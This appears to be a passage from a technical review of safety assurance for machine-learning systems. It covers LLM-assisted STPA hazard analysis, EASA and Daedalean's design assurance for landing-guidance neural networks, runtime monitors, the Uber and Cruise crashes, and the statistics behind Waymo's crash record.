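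Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the effort further by using the language model GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. With its help, they listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

Much of the remaining work is checking the results. At one minute each, a person would need about 19 hours to read 1,159 hazards. Even the shortened list is five times as long as the handbook recommends, and it includes entries such as the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues then designed controls for this entry and two others, poor personalisation and the lack of a way to withdraw consent, but not for the more obvious physical danger on the list, that the app might recommend a trail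 in hazardous conditions. They chose these entries only as an illustration, but the choice shows why someone still has to set priorities.

The researchers found some hazards they said they would not otherwise have anticipated. They did not count how many of the 1,159 were false or how many real hazards GPT-4o missed, so the example gives no error rate. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do considerably better. Hong and colleagues want developers to keep judging relevance and severity themselves, and they warn that people without safety training may do a more superficial analysis when a model makes it easy.

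### Probabilities and completeness

The main objection to STPA is that it neither estimates the probability of an accident nor proves that the list of hazards is complete. Analysts could use the underwater robot's fault tree to derive a maximum error rate for the classifier from a tolerable accident rate. STPA produces constraints, such as keeping 0.25 m from a tree, but does not specify how often the drone may break them. It also assumes the worst conditions, so it does not show which scenarios are likely. Analysts can rank hazards by how serious the losses would be, but a rare scenario may then rank the same as a daily one.

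Leveson replies that many of these probabilities would be meaningless. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), she accepts that engineers can reasonably assign probabilities to random hardware failures. Software does not fail at random, and neither do people, whose behaviour depends on the situation. A program can follow its requirements every time and still be unsafe because the requirements are wrong. Even hardware estimates can be wrong. The handbook describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had expected cells to vent once in ten million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

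But even a fixed program has a failure probability in Pai's sense, because its operating conditions vary. An STPA scenario can therefore identify a condition to test, and records of use can show how often it occurs. Suppose that 70% of the drone's encounters with trees happen in calm air, 20% in a wind of 4.5 m/s and 10% in a wind of 9 m/s. The observed failure rates in these conditions are 0%, 5% and 45% respectively, so the overall rate would be 5.5%. Grounding the drone in 9 m/s winds would reduce it to about 1.1%.

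Twenty flights at each level are far too few to make such a figure reliable. Twenty flights in calm air without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%, which would nearly triple the total. The calculation also covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so it may be incomplete.

Defenders of STPA answer that its structure makes gaps easier to find. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal way of writing loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for missing ones. Reviewers can also check whether the analysts considered all four kinds of unsafe action for every command in the diagram. But the diagram may lack a controller or a command, and the handbook notes that it does not usually show physical relationships, such as parts close enough together for fire to spread. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that their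 version of STPA cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario. Finding every scenario becomes harder as the range of possible behaviour grows, as in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most capable AI models.

Comparing two independent analyses gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The same calculation applies to the collision-avoidance system's hazards. Counted at STPA's level of detail, STPA found 22 hazards, FMEA found 19, and 11 were common to both. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. The methods found 30 between them, so they would have missed about eight. The true number is probably higher, because obvious hazards are likely to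 appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

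## Design assurance for a landing-guidance neural network

STPA does not estimate probabilities, but aviation authorities ask for them. If a failure could destroy an aircraft, they expect evidence that it will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a start-up in Zurich, ran two joint projects on how a neural network could meet the authorities' demands for evidence. The two reports, both titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* and published in 2020 and 2021, propose using statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a trained model performs on new data, as part of the evidence for certification.

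The 2020 report uses a landing-guidance system as its example. The current version of the 2021 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), uses a camera system for detecting other aircraft. Daedalean also developed and flew the landing system in a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes that work in detail.

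### The landing task

According to figures that Balduzzi and colleagues cite, 41% of accidents involving small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing. Large airports guide pilots with radio beams that mark the correct descent path. Daedalean's system provides similar guidance from a single forward-facing camera, by day, in good visibility and on hard-surfaced runways.

One neural network finds runways in the image. After the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, another network extracts the runway's geometry from that part of the image. Conventional software uses the geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway, smooths the results over time, and reports how far the aircraft is from the descent path. A separate check looks for images unlike those the system was designed for.

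The networks process one picture at a time and have no memory of earlier ones. Cima and colleagues recommend this division to keep the learned part as small as possible, because engineers can analyse conventional software by established methods. A single network that turned camera pictures directly into rudder movements would be much harder to assess.

### The W-shaped process

Aircraft makers usually draw development as a V. Engineers work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA and Daedalean added a second V to make a W. Engineers produce a trained model in the first V and turn it into software for the aircraft's computer in the second.

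| Step | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Decide what the learned component must achieve. |
| Data management | Define the operating conditions, then collect and label the training, validation and test pictures. |
| Learning process management | Choose the error measures, the candidate networks and the method of selecting one. |
| Model training | Train the candidates and compare them on the validation set. |
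| Learning process verification | Test the chosen model, estimate its error on new pictures and study its failures. |
| Model implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer. |
| Inference model verification | Check accuracy, speed and memory use on that computer. |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data covered the operating conditions and that the team used them correctly. |
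| Requirements verification | Test the system against the original requirements. |

The independent check of the data matters because the test set can share the training set's gaps. Cima and colleagues show a Daedalean development model that misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter, probably because its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. A test set without traffic cones would not have exposed the problem.

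EASA said in 2020 that the W-shaped process would be key to approving machine learning in safety-critical uses. Much of the process resembles AMLAS, the method used to build SMIRK's safety case. It differs in that it tries to calculate a limit on the model's error in use.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Balduzzi and colleagues give the typical form:

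P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ.

E_in is the model's average error on the development data, and E_out is its expected error on inputs from the operational profile. The gap between them is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if a model is wrong on 1% of the development pictures and ε is 0.5 percentage points, its error rate in use is below 1.5%, unless the development sample is unrepresentative by chance. The bound holds only if the developers draw the pictures independently from the same distribution as those the aircraft will encounter in use.

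Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its true value, provides a simple way to calculate ε. For K candidate models and n pictures,

ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n).

The table applies this to a million pictures at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01).

| Models that the pictures could have helped to select | K | ε, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One model, fixed before the test | 1 | 0.16 |
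| A shortlist compared on the test set | 100 | 0.22 |
| Every setting of a million 32-bit parameters | 2^32,000,000 | 333 |

The last row gives a bound based on the training set. Training could have chosen any setting of the parameters, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. This pushes it above 100%, which makes it useless because no error rate can be that high. Tighter bounds exist, but EASA acknowledges in its guidance that such bounds are usually too loose for large networks, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out. In the same guidance, EASA asks developers for quantifiable generalisation guarantees.

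The test-set version is valid because the developers finalize the model before they see the test results. Learning theory then adds little to an ordinary statistical test, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare. If the model makes no errors on a million independent pictures, the zero-failure rule limits its error rate to about 4.6 in a million at 99% confidence, about 350 times tighter than the 0.16% from Hoeffding's inequality.

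*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* avoids statistics for a network that reproduces a lookup table. Developers run the network on every point of the table's grid and store each deviation from the table's value. Camera images have far too many possible values to test this way. Even a 512 × 512 tile in Daedalean's aircraft detector contains 786,432 numbers.

### From one picture to one landing

The bound applies to a single picture drawn at random, but the hazard is wrong guidance at any point during a landing. Suppose the network processes 600 pictures in the last minute of an approach and has a 1% chance of being badly wrong on each. If the errors are independent and one bad picture is enough to mislead the aircraft, about 99.8% of landings will go wrong.

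Filtering is meant to prevent this. A Kalman filter, a standard method in navigation, predicts the aircraft's position from its earlier position and motion, then shifts the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement, so one very inaccurate measurement has a limited effect. For simplicity, the table assumes a filter that gives wrong guidance only after five bad pictures in a row.

| Filter and pattern of errors | Landings with wrong guidance |
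|---|---|
| No filter, independent errors | 99.8% |
| Filter, independent errors | About 1 in 17 million |
| Filter, errors in runs of 20 pictures | About 26% |

The error rate per picture is 1% in every row. In the last row, the errors come in two-second runs, averaging 0.3 runs per landing, and the filter fails on every run.

Runs of errors are likely because successive pictures show the same runway in the same light through the same lens. Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. In the first, a network fails on one picture because of an accidental detail, and changing a single pixel might correct it. A filter handles these errors well. In the second, the network is weak in a whole region of its operating conditions, perhaps because it had few training examples there, and its errors continue for as long as the aircraft stays in that region.

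A filter cannot remove a constant error either. If the network always places the runway two metres too far left, the smoothed position will also be two metres off. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether the errors average to zero, and to measure them separately under different operating conditions. Balduzzi and colleagues also examined how long errors persist across successive pictures, which a test score for single pictures does not show. For the aircraft detector, the public version of the EASA report omits the analysis of tracking and full-system integration for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check how the error per picture affects the complete system.

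The same dependence also weakens the test, as it did for pedestrians on video. A million pictures at 600 per landing come from only about 1,667 landings. If the landings are the independent trials, Hoeffding's ε rises from 0.16 to 4.0 percentage points. If the errors depend mainly on the runway and there were only 50 runways, ε is 23 points.

The FAA project's test flights in Florida in March 2021 provided a much smaller sample. Balduzzi and colleagues report two flights with eighteen approaches, although their appendix lists twenty plots. They judged that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The flights were useful for finding problems in real conditions, but they included too few approaches to establish a low failure rate. Even eighteen flawless approaches would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 15%.

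### A billion flight hours

One failure in a billion flight hours is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. FAA guidance relaxes the target for small aircraft, to one in a million hours for the lightest single-engine class, but that is still one failure in about 114 years.

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as one in a billion. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for t hours without failing. An assessor with no other knowledge should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failure, and a chance of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. An assessor could start with strong confidence in the program, but would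 need other evidence to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the available kinds of evidence fell several orders of magnitude short.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reaches a similar conclusion. It also argues that engineers cannot solve the problem by running two separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both would fail together once in ten billion hours. But if only 1% of one program's failures also affect the other, both fail together once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the allowed rate. Measuring that 1% means observing joint failures, which are so rare that the test would again take far too long.

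Both papers concern software in general, not neural networks. The limits of testing are largely not a problem for conventional avionics because, as Pai noted, aviation guidelines assign no failure probability to software. EASA and Daedalean's approach does assign one to the learned model, so those limits apply directly.

### Sharing the burden with monitors

The usual reply is that no single component has to meet the one-in-a-billion target, because a fault tree can divide it among several layers of protection. The figures in this example are invented.

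| Event | Permitted probability | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network and filter give lasting wrong guidance. | 1 in 10,000 landings | 30,000 landings |
| The monitor misses it. | 1 in 1,000 such cases | 3,000 cases of wrong guidance |
| The pilot misses it too. | 1 in 100 of the remaining cases | 300 cases that the monitor missed |

The product is one in a billion landings, and the tests need about 33,000 trials instead of three billion. However, the trials for the monitor and the pilot are hard to obtain. Wrong guidance should get past the monitor once in ten million landings, so collecting 300 natural cases to test the pilot would take three billion landings. Developers have to stage the cases in a simulator instead and assume that staged failures resemble real ones. For example, a low sun that blinds the camera might also blind the pilot, and a simulator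 might not reproduce this.

There is more reason to expect two layers to fail independently when their failures have different physical causes than when the layers are similar programs. Satellite navigation does not depend on light, so it could check the camera's position estimate. But Balduzzi and colleagues also wanted to know whether the landing system could serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails, and in that role it would have to work without this check.

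Some engineers would rely mostly on the monitor for safety. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep this from affecting safety. The monitor detects unsafe behaviour and a trusted backup takes over. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing aircraft that works this way, stopping if the network's estimate of the centreline disagrees with that of a conventional vision program, or if other navigation data shows the aircraft too far off course.

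Cima and colleagues accept this design where a simple backup exists, but doubt that it works in general. Stopping is not always safe, even on a runway, and an aircraft in the air cannot stop. A monitor that can recognise a wrong runway position may need to be as complex as the network it checks, and switching to the backup can cause new problems. Even a perfect monitor only reports that the network has failed, and a network that fails on every landing is useless to a pilot. They would therefore hold the network, filter and out-of-distribution check together to a high standard, even if another system limits the aircraft's behaviour. They leave open how much credit such a system might receive.

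Monitoring still reduces the harm from a failure. In the hazard table for the aircraft detector, total loss of the function is "minor" if the crew gets a warning and "major" if it does not. The network fails equally often in both cases, but a warned crew knows to look for traffic.

EASA's guidance lists the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation as things to monitor. Geometry can help monitor the output, since the predicted corners of a runway should form a shape that a real runway could have. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the internal representation by studying the computations inside a landing network.

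### Aviation's AI rules in late 2026

EASA used the reports in its first guidance on machine learning, which covered systems that assist people. A second version, published in March 2024, also covered people and AI working in teams. It includes Daedalean's landing system as a worked example, but EASA states that the document is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. EASA also left advanced automation for a later edition, so the document does not cover fully autonomous landing, where an undetected error by the network would be most dangerous. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for comment.

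The guidance states objectives but leaves much of the method unspecified. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use. It also finds little advice on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for a network's data and tests. In the United States, the FAA's final report on its 2021–2024 research, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

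EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that is meant to supply more of the method for aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. EUROCAE circulated a draft for comment in August 2025, with publication then planned for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The accompanying use cases were due by mid-2026, but the committee now plans to publish them in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

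## Driverless cars: crashes, mileage and safety cases

Daedalean's test flights included about eighteen approaches, far too few to measure a failure rate. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, so researchers can now measure some of their crash rates directly. Investigators can also learn from individual crashes by tracing each one to a decision that somebody made or failed to make.

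### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian who kept changing category

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

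| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
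| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than the software's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it therefore sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39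 mph.

The recorded speeds and distances suggest that a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have given the car just enough room to stop. It was then about 48 metres from the collision point and, braking within the software's own limits, could have stopped in about 42 metres.

The perception system was deficient, since it never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB accepts that classification is difficult and that a system under development will make mistakes. It criticises Uber mainly for failing to plan for them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block. Their training also covered jaywalkers. People inside the company therefore knew about the hazard, but the software's design did not account for it. Using STPA, Rismani and colleagues found similar failures of feedback between teams.

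Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked the operators' behaviour, although cameras recorded them, and it had no corporate safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

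The 50,000 trips were too few to show that the cars had as low a death rate as American drivers, who had about one death per 92 million miles. At 11.2 miles per loop, the trips come to about 560,000 miles. By the zero-failure rule, that many miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below one per 187,000 miles. The count also misses some of the software's failures when an operator takes over in dangerous situations.

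### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise then hit her. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three software errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. As a result, the car continued instead of making an emergency stop.

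All three are errors of perception, but they mattered because of the manoeuvre that followed. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a danger, but it is unsafe when a person may be trapped. An analyst using STPA would have asked when the command "pull over" becomes unsafe, and could have turned the answer into a requirement that the car stay still unless it could locate the person. It is harder to establish whether Cruise's engineers had considered this, because the commissioned reports did not cover the company's safety engineering.

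California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state's motor vehicle department said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined over 200,000 documents. According to Rogerson (2024), in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, it blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality.

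The review was not fully independent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors. The findings were still serious for Cruise. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

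The failure to disclose left regulators with incomplete evidence for deciding on a permit, though it did not cause the woman's injuries. A regulator who learns only of the initial collision will look for a flaw in how the car detects pedestrians and may miss the flaw in how it pulls over.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's safety case

Developers did not have to submit a safety case before testing a car in Arizona in 2018. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what such a case should contain. The case covers the whole product throughout its life, including maintenance, software updates and the people who operate or encounter it. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show whether the claims still hold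 once the product is in use.

Neither UL 4600 nor ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the AI components rather than the whole vehicle, sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. A list of hazards might have led Uber's engineers to explain how the car would respond to jaywalkers, but no list can ensure that the explanation is sound.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, says it uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the company's approach as layered, credible and dynamic.

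- **Layered.** Waymo divides the hazards among the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. A failed sensor would belong to the first layer, running a red light to the second, and bad advice from a remote assistant to the third. Each layer has its own acceptance criteria.
- **Credible.** A separate review, the Case Credibility Assessment, examines whether the argument and evidence deserve to be trusted.
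- **Dynamic.** Before release, the claim of safety is a prediction. Data from the road then strengthen or weaken it.

Waymo evaluates every new combination of software and hardware against the criteria before release. Afterwards, it checks whether performance on the road matches the figures that justified the approval. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this practice. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase ISO also uses. Waymo's public safety page does not give the numerical limits behind this goal, so readers cannot repeat the derivation from that page, whereas in principle they could for the underwater robot.

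### The crash record to June 2026

The page does give detailed crash data. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method for rare events and treat the human rate as known.

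| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The human mileage is so great that nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's small number of crashes, which is why the interval is wider for serious injuries than for all injuries.

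The human figures come from police crash reports and traffic counts in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a good deal within a city. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet operator's records give the rate per driver, so comparing them with the rate for all traffic would make the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

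The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so in some of these a human driver may have run into the back of a Waymo. A safety engineer would want to know how often this happened and whether the Waymo had braked needlessly.

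### Who did the comparison, and what it leaves out

Waymo's own researchers wrote most of these studies. Journals have reviewed the methods, and the company publishes the crash lists and mileage so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. The crash data come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 88% in property-damage claims and 92% in bodily-injury claims. When the comparison was limited to drivers of recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

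*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot show that the overall crash rate is lower.

The most contestable adjustment is for unreported crashes. Driverless-car operators must report every injury, but human drivers report only some of theirs to the police. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises their injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments.

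The choice of human drivers for comparison affects the conclusion more. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the comparison shows whether replacing today's average driving with Waymo's reduces crashes. But a regulator might reasonably expect a machine to match a sober, attentive driver. Waymo uses such a driver in its simulations but says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate the corresponding crash rate. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

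According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The result therefore applies only to those conditions, just as any safety case applies only within its operational design domain. The data exclude some harm by definition. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, even if the car may have contributed, because police data do not count such vehicles either. Waymo's data also omit harm without a collision, such as a death caused by a car that blocks an ambulance. In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, the journalist Andrew J. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

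### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many would be enough. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse takes

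3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are now very close to this figure. They would support the claim only if none of the crashes had been fatal, and the three serious crashes may include deaths. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

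Demonstrating an improvement is much harder once deaths occur. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with 54 for human drivers. That is roughly the smallest difference that could show, at 95% confidence, that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the second quarter of 2026, judging by its totals for March and June. At that pace, 5 billion miles would take about 24 years.

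If the true reduction in deaths were as large as the reduction in serious injuries, far fewer miles would be enough. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations leave out new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

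### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation does not account for design reviews, simulation or backup systems. Bayesian inference can account for them by combining an assessor's initial confidence with the mileage. But it normally requires a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. If an assessor uses a convenient mathematical curve to supply these probabilities, the curve may affect the answer more than the evidence does.

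*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a few statements that evidence can support, and the method uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with them. In the paper's example, the assessor has confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, set at a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also assumes a rate of at least one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because even perfect software cannot prevent every mechanical failure.

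With no deaths so far, the least favourable case has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets the goal ε, or its rate is just above the limit p that the developer wants to claim. A car slightly above the limit is the unacceptable car that mileage has most difficulty exposing. After n miles without a death,

odds that the claim is true ≈ θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in the earlier example of a good and a bad detector. A 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. With p set to the human rate, the formula gives these distances:

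| Initial confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Strong prior evidence can thus reduce the required mileage by about 200 million miles compared with the RAND figure, while weak prior evidence adds as many. But it is bold to start out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from simple safety monitors that don't rely on machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and from how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. Uber's car in Tempe had no corporate safety plan behind it to support such confidence, and it ran without its factory-fitted emergency brake.

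One death raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, according to the method's full formula. The least favourable "good" car now has a death rate at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so a single death makes the assessor strongly suspect that the car is the bad one. If the good car's rate were exactly ε, the requirement would be about 500 million miles. Most of the requirement after a death therefore comes from the assessor's choice of floor, which has no effect when nobody has died.

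The method also never supports a death rate below ε, however many miles the car drives without a death, because the assessor gave no reason to think the car was better than the goal. Zhao and colleagues add that the most conservative assumptions for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, can give a dangerously optimistic answer for another, such as the average expected death rate.

Companies put a few cars on the road and add more as the safe miles accumulate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping", a term from work by Bishop and colleagues. It is probably unavoidable, because companies can only accumulate hundreds of millions of miles by putting cars on the road. Starting with a small fleet also limits the harm if the initial confidence was misplaced, since fewer cars can injure fewer people before the error is discovered.

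### Miles driven by the previous software

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but Waymo and its competitors keep changing their software. If an update alters the car's behaviour, miles driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a new version of a driverless car. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The number of miles the new version must drive to support the same claim depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

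| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old version needed because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design but has no separate evidence about the new version's. If there is a 10% chance that the old version missed its goal and a 20% chance that the new one is worse, the chance that the new one misses the goal could be as high as 30%. Developers can avoid much of this increase by gathering direct evidence about the new version, for example by repeating the verification. The same arithmetic applies when a company takes unchanged software to a new city.

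Waymo's main comparison with human drivers combines the miles from all its releases. The company says that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and that it relies on the safety case to show that each new release is safe. Both points are reasonable, but they leave little road evidence that any individual release is safe. If a release runs for one month, or about 17 million miles, human drivers would average between three and four serious crashes over the same distance. A month with none would show only that the release's rate was slightly below the human rate. A release with five times Waymo's usual rate of serious crashes would still have about a 40% chance of a month without one.

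Less serious crashes provide an earlier warning. At its average rate, Waymo would have eleven or twelve injury crashes in such a month, so a doubling would be fairly easy to notice. But a fault that affects only one uncommon situation might not change even this number.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars over a software defect that could make them pass such a bus after first slowing or stopping. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Waymo said it had completed the recall's software update on all of them in November.

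A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports the regulator as saying that most of the incidents it identified took place after the update. NHTSA will investigate their causes and has not concluded that the remedy failed. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

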